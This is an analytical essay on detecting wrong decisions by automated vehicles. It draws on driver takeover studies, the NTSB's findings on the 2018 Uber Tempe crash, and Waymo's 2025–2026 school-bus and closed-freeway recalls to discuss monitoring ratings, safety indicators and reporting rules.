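Companies that test automated vehicles in California have to report their disengagements. Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, analysed the reports for September 2014 to November 2015. They found that after a system failure, test drivers took control in an average of 0.83 s at Google and 0.84 s at Mercedes-Benz. Song, Chitturi and Noyce (2021), in *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences*, give a range of 0.83 to 0.87 s from three analyses of such reports.

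In the worked example, braking has to start within 2.8 s of the 60 m mark. A monitor that alerts a driver instead of braking must therefore give the alert by about 2.0 s. At 80 km/h on a dry road, the deadline for braking is 0.6 s, so the average test driver would brake too late even if alerted at the 60 m mark.

California's regulator measures reaction time from when the car alerts the driver, so these figures exclude the time a person needs to notice a problem unaided. The drivers were also trained and paid to be ready, and the averages don't show how slow some responses were. At Mercedes-Benz, the standard deviation was 0.90 s, larger than the average, so some drivers must have taken much longer than a second.

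### Noticing without an alert

In a silent failure, the driver first has to realise that the car isn't going to brake. In the worked example, normal braking becomes overdue only 1.3 s before the deadline, so the driver has those 1.3 s to notice and press the pedal. Song and colleagues cite an average brake reaction time of 1.13 s for car drivers, which would leave less than 0.2 s to spare.

In the experiment closest to the worked example, described in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) had 76 people supervise a car on a Swedish test track. The car seemed automated, but a hidden safety driver controlled it. It followed another vehicle for 30 minutes at up to 70 km/h. The vehicle ahead then changed lane and revealed a stationary balloon car or a garbage bag about 60 m, or 3 s, away. The test car neither braked nor gave a warning. Twenty-one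 drivers hit the object, including 8 of the 30 who faced the balloon car.

The researchers had told the drivers to intervene when necessary and gave objects in the lane as an example. All but one of the drivers kept their eyes on the road for the last 2 seconds, so inattention during that time doesn't explain the crashes either. About half of those who crashed never steered, and none braked. In an earlier analysis that Pipkorn and colleagues cite, 95% of them said they had expected the car to act.

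The balloon-car group had only 30 drivers, so the true crash rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 46%. The drivers also had less time than in the worked example, where the obstacle is 4.3 s away. Still, a driver who fails about one time in four only weakly supports a monitoring rating of 5.

Simulators let researchers test more dangerous situations. In *From Awareness to Intent*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) exposed 48 drivers to six silent failures each, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind an advertising board. Drivers did not take over in 32 of the 218 recorded events. The average takeover came 1.1 s before the collision, though this figure may count the missed takeovers as zero. If so, the average without them would be about 1.3 s, still less than the 1.5 s that the car in the worked example needs to stop.

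The simulator paused as soon as a driver braked or steered, and the researchers counted either reaction as a success. Their success rate of about 85% therefore measures how often drivers reacted, which is probably more often than they would have avoided a crash. Drivers took over about 0.6 s later at night than by day, and about 1.1 s later when something initially hid the hazard.

Drivers' responses to steering errors vary widely with the situation. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues, 2020) notes that drivers in earlier laboratory studies responded within about 1–2 s when the need to steer was obvious. In the paper's own experiment, in which the car drifted off course in a bend, response times depended on how severe the failure was and whether the driver had another mental task. But *Behavioral Research and Practical Models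 of Drivers' Attention* (2021) cites a study in which 75% of participants could not keep the car in its lane after the automation switched off without warning. In *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, none of 32 drivers stayed in their lane when the system reached its limits in a bend.

The same 32 drivers also experienced needless emergency braking, and 25 of them failed to override it with the accelerator. A developer therefore can't assume that a driver will override braking triggered by a monitor's false alarm.

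Many of these experiments probably overstate how well drivers would do on the road, where the first dangerous failure may come after months without one. Wang and colleagues let each driver practise one silent failure first. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delft simulator study in which the car failed to detect a motorcyclist in every automated trial, and the 24 drivers knew that the system might cause collisions. That design suits the study's purpose of measuring how much control drivers felt they had.

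### The Tempe collision

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 test vehicle from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle was running Uber's experimental driving system with one safety driver on board. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the collision from the vehicle's data and videos. According to its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the system detected the woman 5.6 s before impact, when the vehicle was travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h), but never classified her as a pedestrian.

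| Time before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 s | Unknown object (lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left |
| 3.8–2.7 s | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between stationary and along the lane to the left |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left |
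| 1.5 s | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 s | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software normally predicted an object's path from its past positions, but it discarded them whenever the object's classification changed. After each change, it treated the woman as stationary or assumed that she would travel along the lane, as a vehicle or bicycle normally does. Uber had also not designed it to expect pedestrians to cross outside a crosswalk. It therefore failed to predict that she would walk into the car's path. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip.

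At 1.5 s before impact, the software planned to steer around the pedestrian. By 1.2 s this was no longer possible, and the software classified the situation as an emergency. It then held back braking for one second, which Uber called "action suppression". The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the software did not alert the operator when the delay began. Uber said it had added the delay to prevent false alarms from causing needless extreme manoeuvres.

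After the delay, the software could brake hard only if doing so would prevent the collision. Uber had limited braking to 7 m/s² and its rate of increase to 5 m/s³, so braking needed 1.4 s to reach its maximum, longer than the time left when the software recognised the emergency. Because the software could no longer prevent the collision within these limits, it sounded an alert 0.2 s before impact and planned only a gradual slowdown.

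The operator was streaming a video on her phone. She looked down about 6 s before impact and looked up about 1 s before it. She began to steer 0.02 s before the car hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h), and braked 0.7 s afterward. She told investigators that she had been using the vehicle's tablet, but its records show no interaction at that time.

### When somebody could have acted

An attentive operator could probably have prevented the collision. The car came out of a bend 3.9 s and 74 m before impact, and the streetlights gave enough light to see the woman. The NTSB calculated that full braking within the next 1.9 s would have stopped the car in time. It estimated that an attentive operator had 2 to 4 s to notice her and respond, allowing for uncertainty about when a driver would first have seen her. The 2.8 s in the worked example falls within this range.

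A monitor could have treated the changing classifications as a warning sign. If it had kept the woman's past positions when her classification changed, it could also have measured her movement towards the car's lane. With the response delay and braking from the worked example, a car at this speed needs about 1.9 s to stop, so acting 2.6 s before impact would have been early enough. Waiting until 1.5 s before impact, when the software placed her partly in the lane, would have been too late for a full stop.

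Uber later replayed the sensor data through newer software that kept an object's history when its classification changed. The company reported that this version classified the woman correctly 4.5 s before the original time of impact and started braking more than 4 s before impact. The replay shows that the sensor data were good enough, but it is weak evidence that the new software would handle other unusual pedestrians, because Uber already knew which case it had to solve.

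The Volvo's factory emergency braking might also have helped. Uber had disabled it during automated driving because the two sets of radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no rule for which of two commands to prioritize. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, the factory system warned the driver 2.5 s before impact and braked at 1.4 s. It avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Braking this late worked because slowing the car gave her time to walk out of its path, whereas a stationary vehicle would have stayed there.

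Even 1.2 s before impact, braking could have reduced the harm. With a 0.5 s response delay and 7 m/s² of braking, the impact speed would have been roughly 30 mph instead of 39 mph. Alerting the driver then would have helped much less, because a driver with the average reaction time of 0.83 s would have taken control less than 0.4 s before impact.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision of operators among the contributing factors. Uber's concern about false alarms was reasonable, but its solution relied on the operator just when the software could not handle the situation alone. After the crash, the company removed the delay, allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of a collision and kept Volvo's emergency braking switched on. It reported no increase in false alarms, but it was then testing at no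 more than 25 mph, so this is weak evidence about how the changes would work on faster roads.

### Why attention falls as the system improves

Uber's test fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times. Each uneventful trip gives an operator more reason to think constant watching is unnecessary. The NTSB calls the resulting inattention "automation complacency" and cites research in which people were worse at detecting failures in systems that seldom failed.

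The California reports show how rarely drivers may get to practice taking over. Mercedes-Benz had almost one disengagement per mile, while Google's rate fell to about one in 5,500 miles by the end of the period. At 30 mph, that is about 185 hours of driving between disengagements. Yet drivers at both companies reacted equally fast to alerts on average, perhaps because an alert makes even a bored driver aware that something is wrong. But Dixit and colleagues found that reaction times rose as drivers covered more miles, and attribute this to growing trust.

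This loss of attention can cancel much of the benefit of better software. If a developer reduces dangerous errors from 100 to 10 per million kilometres, but the share that drivers miss rises from 5% to 28%, the number of uncaught errors falls only from 5 to 2.8. A team that lowers the occurrence score in its FMEA therefore has to check whether it can still justify a monitoring rating that relies on the driver.

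A second person can help but costs more. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators per vehicle from two to one, and the remaining operator also had to record events on the tablet. Uber returned to two operators when testing resumed.

### What a driver-monitoring camera can detect

A camera that faces the driver can measure where the driver is looking and for how long. This would have been enough to detect the problem in Tempe, where the operator looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. Her longest glance lasted 26.5 s. Uber had such a camera in the vehicle, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. Uber later installed a system that alerts the operator and a supervisor when the operator looks away for several seconds.

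However, a camera can't determine whether a driver understands that the car is about to make a mistake. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) first reported the test-track crashes and found that reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel but didn't prevent the crashes. Requiring drivers to hold the wheel made no clear difference, since 9 of 30 crashed with the requirement and 12 of 46 without it.

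Trust was much more closely related to whether drivers crashed. Of the 46 drivers who reported high trust in the car's ability to handle the obstacle, 21 crashed, while none of the 26 with low trust did. Pipkorn and colleagues asked about trust only after the event, so the experience may have influenced the answers. A camera also can't measure trust directly.

Drivers' behaviour earlier in the drive may provide some indirect evidence of who will crash. *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction* (2019) used recordings of 54 of the test-track drivers to develop a prediction algorithm. The three warning signs were looking at the road too little, staring too fixedly at its centre and responding slowly to reminders. Of the drivers who crashed, 70% looked at the road too little. These signs could help determine when a car should restrict automation, but they need testing on other drivers, since a small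 group can easily produce patterns that don't recur elsewhere.

The car could also show drivers what it has detected. Wang and colleagues projected boxes around detected objects, the planned path, or both onto the driver's view. In the worked example, a missing box could reveal that perception has missed the stationary vehicle before braking is due. If the prediction is wrong instead, the box would appear and might reassure the driver, but the planned path would run through the vehicle. Boxes alone improved drivers' reported awareness of the situation, while displays with the planned path increased trust. The type of display had no statistically clear direct effect on whether drivers took over. Greater trust isn't necessarily an improvement, since drivers with high trust crashed on the test track.

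Some researchers would have the human drive instead of watching the computer for rare mistakes. In a simulator study with 91 participants, de Winter and co-workers tested designs in which the computer takes over only when an eye tracker detects that the driver is distracted.

### What drivers' interventions record

When a driver intervenes, the car can log it, and developers use these logs to find dangerous decisions and train software to predict disengagements. But drivers take over for many reasons. For *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?*, Nordhoff and De Winter (2023) interviewed 103 users of Tesla's driver-assistance systems, Autopilot and FSD Beta. Some had intervened because the car steered towards adjacent traffic or ran a red light. Others expected a failure, felt embarrassed by the car's behaviour, wanted to spare a passenger discomfort or enjoyed driving.

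The interviewees came from online Tesla communities and 91% were men, so the study can't establish how common each reason is among drivers in general. It does show that identical log entries can reflect anything from a prevented crash to a driver's personal preference. In the worked example, if the driver brakes at the 60 m mark, no one can find out whether the car would have braked half a second later.

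Simulation can resolve some of this ambiguity. Google counted only interventions that safe operation required, and simulated what would have happened without them. Dixit and colleagues report that 13 of Google's 69 manual disengagements would have ended in a collision. The other 56 involved problems such as misread traffic lights or failures to yield properly. This breakdown is far more useful than a raw count of interventions, although the number of collisions depends on how realistically Google simulated the other road users.

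The log also leaves out every error that the driver missed. Interventions may become less frequent because the car has improved or because its drivers trust it more. Dixit and colleagues found that manual disengagements were more frequent in months with more automatic ones, with a correlation of 0.73. They interpret this to mean that drivers who see the system fail trust it less and intervene more. Difficult roads could also produce this correlation. An assessor should therefore ask for the outcomes of simulated interventions and a separate search for missed errors before accepting a low intervention rate as evidence of safety.

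### When a remote assistant gets involved

A robotaxi has no driver to intervene, and its remote assistants usually step in only when the car requests help. Waymo has compared its service to phoning a friend. The car sends a question about a confusing situation, and a person answers while the car remains in control of the driving. This works well when a car has stopped at a blocked lane and can't find a way past. In the worked example, the car may never request help, because it can miss a vehicle or make a confident wrong prediction without detecting a problem.

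In California's older disengagement data, an automatic disengagement resembles a request for remote help because the system has recognised a problem. Google's 69 manual disengagements, however, depended on a person in the car deciding to act. Without that person, a remote assistant who waits for requests might have learned of the 13 impending collisions only after they happened.

Even when the car does ask for help, the answer may come too late to prevent a collision. If it takes 10 s to connect an assistant and get an answer, a car at 50 km/h travels 139 m in the meantime. The car therefore has to recognise the danger and slow down by itself, and the assistant can then help it continue safely.

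An operator could instead have assistants watch the cars continuously, but they would face the same problem as the safety driver in Tempe, with a video delay and no physical sense of the car's motion. The operator could also call an assistant when a separate monitor raises an alarm, for example because two perception channels disagree. This can bring in a person even when the driving software is confident, but only if the monitor detects the error. In an FMEA row for a confident wrong decision, the team should therefore base the monitoring rating on that monitor and on how quickly the car can respond, and give no credit for an assistant who only answers the car's requests.

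## Finding wrong decisions across a fleet before someone is hurt

A wrong decision that neither the car nor a person catches often hurts nobody, because the obstacle moves or the lane is empty. The car still records the drive, and other cars with the same software are likely to repeat the mistake in the same situation. A company that finds the mistake in one record can therefore correct it across the whole fleet. The correction comes too late to prevent the original mistake, so it does not count toward the monitoring rating (M), but it limits how long the fleet keeps making the mistake.

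### The traces of a harmless mistake

Suppose the stationary vehicle in the worked example turns into a driveway and clears the lane just before the car arrives. Three seconds after the 60 m mark, part of the vehicle is still in the lane. To stop short of it, the car would need to brake at 8.5 m/s², more than its brakes can deliver. The car never brakes, and its passenger may not notice the danger.

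An engineer can find this near miss by calculating, for every moment in the log, how hard the car would have had to brake to avoid a collision. If the result is above 7 m/s², the car could no longer have stopped in time. The calculation requires the other vehicle's position, which the log contains if the error was a wrong prediction. If perception missed the vehicle, the log shows an empty lane, and the engineer first has to run a better detector on the recorded sensor data.

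A search for hard braking finds late detections. If perception detects the vehicle 2.5 s after the 60 m mark, the car has to brake at about 5.3 m/s², which stands out in the log. A car that never detects the vehicle doesn't brake at all, so this search misses the worst case. The search returns many needless stops, which are also worth finding.

Traffic violations can reveal an error even when no other road user is near. Software can detect them by comparing the car's recorded speed and position with the speed limit, the signals and the lane markings. But if the car didn't recognise that a lane was closed, its log may show a legal drive.

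Complaints from the public don't depend on the car's sensors, so they can reveal what the software missed. In May 2026, SFist (2026) reported on a rider's post about a Waymo that drove through cones on a closed freeway at highway speed, with police behind it. But people are more likely to report conspicuous behaviour. In the worked example, the only likely witness is the driver of the other vehicle, who may not have looked in the mirror.

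### Judging a decision with hindsight

An oddly shaped trailer that was hard to recognise at 60 m fills much more of the camera image at 10 m. After the drive, software can identify the trailer in the close-range frames and trace it back through the earlier ones. Because this software doesn't run in the car, it can be larger and slower than the car's computer could handle. Engineers can then replay the log, work out what the car should have done at 60 m and compare that with what it did.

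Reviewers can also misjudge good decisions in hindsight. A car that slows for a van at the kerb was right to do so even if the van stayed put. A fair review therefore uses the true positions at the time of the decision but not what happened afterwards. Predictions need a different test, in which engineers compare many forecasts with what happened, and they can do this without waiting for a crash. If the software gives a 97% probability that a stationary vehicle will drive off, about 3% of the vehicles with that forecast should stay. If 10% stay, the forecasts are too confident.

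The volume of data limits how much anyone can review. Waymo's fleet drove about two million miles a week in October 2025, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). At an average of 20 mph, that is 100,000 hours of driving a week. A team that reviewed a random 1% would find an error that occurs once in a million miles about once a year. Companies therefore have to search for particular patterns, and they miss errors that match none of them. Once someone finds one case, finding others is much easier because engineers can retrieve every similar situation from the logs.

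### Safety performance indicators

UL 4600, an American standard for the safety of autonomous products, provides a more systematic way to use road data. It calls for a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe. A safety performance indicator is a measurement with a threshold that tests one claim in this argument. If the road data cross the threshold, the claim no longer holds, even if nobody has been hurt. For example, the number of hard stops per 1,000 miles becomes a safety performance indicator when the developer ties it to a claim and sets a limit.

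For the worked example, the claim could be that the car issues a braking command for a stationary vehicle while it can still stop by braking at 4 m/s² or less. At 50 km/h, the last chance to do so is at a gap of 31 m, which the car reaches 2.1 s after the 60 m mark and about 0.7 s before full braking becomes too late. An approach counts as late if the car has issued no command by that 31 m gap, whether or not the vehicle later moves. The indicator is the share of all approaches to a stationary vehicle in the lane that are late. An offline detector has to count the approaches, since the car's own software would leave out the vehicles it missed.

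Suppose the safety case allows one late approach in 100,000 and the fleet makes two million approaches a week, so the limit is 20 late approaches a week. If a software update raises the number from 20 to 60, the company can see the problem within days. If one late approach in 200 ends in a collision, the same update raises collisions from about one every ten weeks to about one every three. The company could need months to recognise that increase from crashes alone.

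Other indicators can test the assumptions behind the claim:

| Assumption | Measurement on the road | What a breach would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Perception rarely loses a stationary vehicle for long | Share of approaches with more than ten missed frames in the last 60 m | The detector performs worse than in testing |
| A second perception channel fails in different conditions | Share of one channel's misses that the other channel also misses | The redundancy deserves less credit |
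| Heavy rain accounts for 2% of dangerous encounters | Share of late approaches that occur in heavy rain | The monitor's overall recall comes from the wrong mix of cases |

The developer should set the thresholds before the data arrive, because it is tempting to move a limit that the fleet has just crossed. Indicators also cover only the claims written in the safety case. If it has no claim about school buses, a car can wrongly pass one without crossing any threshold.

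### Stopped school buses

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo's software included features to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including buses. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a release that Waymo deployed broadly in mid-September 2025 changed how the software predicted the behaviour of other road users. As a result, the software sometimes classified a Waymo car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and the car drove on. The sensors still worked, and the car could still brake for a child in its path.

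Waymo dates the first known event to 22 September, when one of its cars slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then proceeded before the bus had retracted its stop arm. Waymo found the event through its own field monitoring, but the filing gives no date for the discovery. On the same day, a Waymo in Atlanta stopped for a school bus, then drove around it and passed close to students who were getting off. NHTSA learned of the Atlanta incident from a media report and opened an investigation on 17 October. The two accounts may describe the same event, and it is unclear whether Waymo or an outsider noticed it first. Given the fleet's mileage, NHTSA considered it highly likely that similar incidents had happened earlier.

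In October, Waymo's engineers analysed a rise in the rate at which its cars passed school buses with the stop arm out, and found the cause. The company decided on 30 October to issue a fix outside its normal release schedule, and updated the fleet between 5 and 17 November. By then the error had lasted eight weeks from the first known event. Waymo attributes 12 citations to it, the last dated 14 November. The rising rate that led engineers to the cause is the kind of signal a safety performance indicator uses, but the cars kept driving near school buses while the engineers worked on the fix.

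Waymo's internal Safety Board made the recall decision on 2 December, after all 3,067 affected cars had received the software update, so the recall did not change how the cars drove. The updated software no longer prioritizes getting out of a bus's way over staying stopped for it. The 10 December filing gave the regulator a formal description of the error and a stated remedy to check.

There was already reason to doubt the remedy. The Austin school district told NHTSA of five more incidents in November, after the update, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Waymo believed its cars now did better than human drivers in these situations. The district had asked the company to stop driving around schools at pick-up and drop-off times, and Tanya Topka, the director of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it had done so. Wilson (2026),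 in *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus*, reports that Waymo declined the district's request.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter dated 3 December, contains two questions that any assessor could reuse. One is how Waymo first learned of each incident, which would show whether its own monitoring or an outsider found most of them. The other is how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus, which is needed to calculate how often the cars made the wrong decision.

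An incident in Austin on 12 January 2026 had a different cause. NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes an empty Waymo that correctly stopped for an oncoming school bus. The car then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

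The November fix could not have prevented this, because the mistake was in the assistant's answer. The car's log would contain an ordinary request and reply, so a search for the original software error would not find this mistake. But the bus had cameras that record vehicles passing its stop arms. These cameras provide separate evidence and fail for different reasons than the car's sensors or a remote assistant.

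NHTSA opened a recall query on 6 November 2026, almost a year after Waymo completed the update on 17 November 2025. Most of the incidents the agency had identified in its first investigation took place after the update. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) counts 2,895 vehicles and lists 19 violations documented by the Austin district and six from Atlanta's schools. The agency wants to know whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

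According to Wilson, Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026. Its cars may have improved, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a violation leads to a citation only if somebody sees it and acts on it. A better indicator would count every stopped school bus the fleet encounters and every one that a Waymo car passes, whatever the cause. Measuring only the error that Waymo corrected in November could have made the fix look like a complete success.

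### Closed freeway lanes

The construction-zone errors came back after two rounds of corrections:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six events, Waymo cars pass ramp closure signs and enter planned construction zones in Phoenix |
| From 20 April | Waymo reviews the events and restricts freeway driving until it has improved its handling of closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into lanes with active construction in the San Francisco Bay Area |
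| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving again |
| 8 June | Waymo decides to recall 3,871 vehicles |
| 16–29 June | Waymo updates the software, and begins to resume freeway driving on 25 June |
| 1 October–6 November | Eight more closed-lane events |
| 9 November | Three more events |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo from its freeways |
| 19 November | Waymo files a second recall, covering 4,488 vehicles |

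The dates up to June come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). An earlier version, which NHTSA received on 17 June, still listed the remedy as pending. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) gives the figures for the autumn events, drawing on the second recall's documents. The Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) quotes a state spokesperson who says the entry of three cars on Route 101 happened on 5 November, so the 9 November date may not be certain.

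According to the June filing, the software either failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards. The first is a perception error. In the second case, the car may have detected the cones and driven between them anyway, and a better cone detector would not prevent that.

Waymo's corrections addressed errors it had already seen. After the Phoenix events, the company improved how its cars identified and responded to freeway closures. The next cars to enter closures did so by driving between cones. The June update therefore improved how cars recognized construction zones, gave these zones higher priority over other hazards and made a car slow down when it detected that it might be in one. It also allowed remote assistants to do more once a car had entered. Eleven more events occurred in the autumn.

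The June update may still have had an effect. The filings give the number of entries but not how many closures the cars handled correctly, and Waymo's fleet was growing. If the cars encountered ten times as many closures in the autumn as in the spring, eleven events would be a large improvement on thirteen. An indicator that measured entries per closure encountered would show whether the cars had improved.

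Cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake at the same cones, just as a second Waymo hit the same towed pickup truck a few minutes after the first. When one car wrongly enters a closed lane, that is therefore a strong warning about the next car. If the company recognises the first entry quickly, it can keep its other cars away from that stretch of road until a person has checked it. On 18 May, this might have prevented up to six of the seven entries, provided the cars entered at the same place and several minutes apart. The first entry is difficult to recognise because the car may treat the closed lane as open. The company could instead learn of the closure from a highway agency's list, a call from the police or a rider's request for help.

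The eight events between 1 October and 6 November were probably harder to notice than the seven on 18 May because they were spread over five weeks. Waymo's cars were still using freeways on 9 November. A threshold on events per day would have caught the May cluster but might have missed the autumn series, so an indicator needs to count events over both short and long periods.

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo from freeways without waiting for a crash. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, a DMV spokesperson explains that Waymo's vehicles repeatedly entered active construction zones with workers present, despite the restrictions and corrections that followed the May events. A Waymo had also tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic. The ban remains until Waymo shows the DMV that it has taken effective corrective action. Potter reports in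 *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the company also stopped its freeway rides in every other market.

Waymo says the closed-lane events arose in unusual circumstances and caused no collisions or injuries. The June filing also lists no collision. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, quotes the company as saying it is working with state officials to resume freeway service. As of 30 November, the second recall had no final remedy beyond keeping the cars off freeways.

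Waymo filed another recall on the same day, this one after a collision. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes a car that followed a police officer's directions until something blocked its view of the officer. Waymo completed the fix on 6 November, before filing the recall.

### Why a low crash rate can hide a repeated error

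Waymo calculates that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, a figure Rivers cites in reporting the two November recalls. The figure's accuracy depends on how closely the roads, traffic and crash counting for the human drivers match those for Waymo's cars. Even if it is exactly right, a fleet could have that crash rate and still make both series of errors.

Suppose, for illustration, that human drivers have one serious crash per 5 million miles. A 95% reduction would bring this to one per 100 million miles, or about one a year for a fleet that drives 2 million miles a week. Vehicles with the school-bus error were on the road for about nine weeks. In that time, such a fleet would drive 18 million miles and have 0.18 serious crashes on average, with an 84% chance of having none. If the error had made serious crashes five times as frequent, the chance of having none would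 still be 41%. Having no serious crash in those weeks is therefore very weak evidence that the error was harmless.

A rate per mile also makes errors in rare situations look unimportant. The 12 citations came within 51 days, roughly one per 1.2 million miles. If a car encounters a stopped school bus once in 10,000 miles, that is one citation per 120 stopped buses, and the true share of violations is higher if some went unreported. A parent at a bus stop has good reason to care more about the rate per bus. Closed freeway lanes also make up a tiny part of all driving, so even frequent errors there would barely affect the overall crash rate.

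Five human drivers passed the same bus in Austin as the Waymo did, so Waymo's claim to do better than people around school buses may be true. But human mistakes are mostly independent, while one software release can introduce the same mistake into thousands of cars in a week. The company can also remove it from all of them, which is impossible with human drivers. A low crash rate is good evidence about the total harm a fleet causes, but weak evidence about detection in any single row of an FMEA, because a fleet can have few crashes while a particular error goes unnoticed.

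### What companies have to report

NHTSA's main reporting rule for automated vehicles, Standing General Order 2021-01, requires companies to report crashes. Under the version that took effect in June 2025, they have five days to report the more serious ones, such as a car striking a pedestrian, and they report less serious ones monthly. When a Waymo struck a child near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, causing minor injuries, the company told NHTSA the same day and filed the required report five days later. The order does not require a report when a car passes a school bus without hitting anybody, so in its December 2025 letter NHTSA asked separately for videos of violations that were not reportable under the order.

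Recall law covers some of these cases, because a behaviour can be a safety defect even if it hasn't caused a crash. However, unless the regulator forces a recall, the company first has to find the error and decide that it is a defect. Waymo made that decision 71 days after the first known school-bus event and 58 days after the first of the construction-zone events in its filing.

More events trigger a report in California. Companies have to report collisions, and those with testing permits also report their disengagements each year. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) covers more than 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025. According to the California State Assembly, nearly half of those miles were driverless, with no safety driver to take control. The Assembly puts Waymo's total under its deployment permit at 61.5 million miles since 2023,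 and takeover reports from testing don't cover those miles either.

The state's 2026 rules partly close this gap. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes broader data reporting and new enforcement tools. California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* explains that authorities can now cite an autonomous vehicle for a violation. Emergency officials can electronically order a company to keep its fleet out of an area, and the company has two minutes to instruct its cars. If a car enters anyway, the company can lose part of its permit, even if the car hits nothing.

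The UN rules matter mainly outside the United States, which does not use UN type approval. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, requires manufacturers to monitor their cars in use and report critical incidents to the approval authority. It gives collisions as an example of these incidents but also mentions potential safety-relevant gaps. Drafts of the broader UN regulation on automated driving systems extend in-service monitoring to other kinds of automated vehicle and cover safety-relevant events that don't involve a collision.

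| Rule | What triggers a report | Does a wrong decision without a crash count? |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA's standing order | A crash | No |
| US recall law | A finding that a safety defect exists | Yes, after somebody has found and classified it |
| California, testing with a safety driver | A collision, or the driver taking control | Yes, if the driver intervenes |
| California, driverless service | A collision, or an event covered by the 2026 data rules | Sometimes, and police can cite a violation they observe |
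| UN Regulation No. 157 | A critical incident or a potential safety gap | Possibly, depending on how the manufacturer classifies it |

Suppose again that the vehicle in the worked example turns into a driveway just in time, and that the car is a driverless robotaxi in California. There is no crash to report under the standing order, no safety driver to intervene and probably no police officer to see a violation. The car didn't brake, so a rule requiring companies to report hard braking wouldn't cover the error either. The regulator will most likely learn of the error only if the company finds it in its own logs and decides it is a defect.
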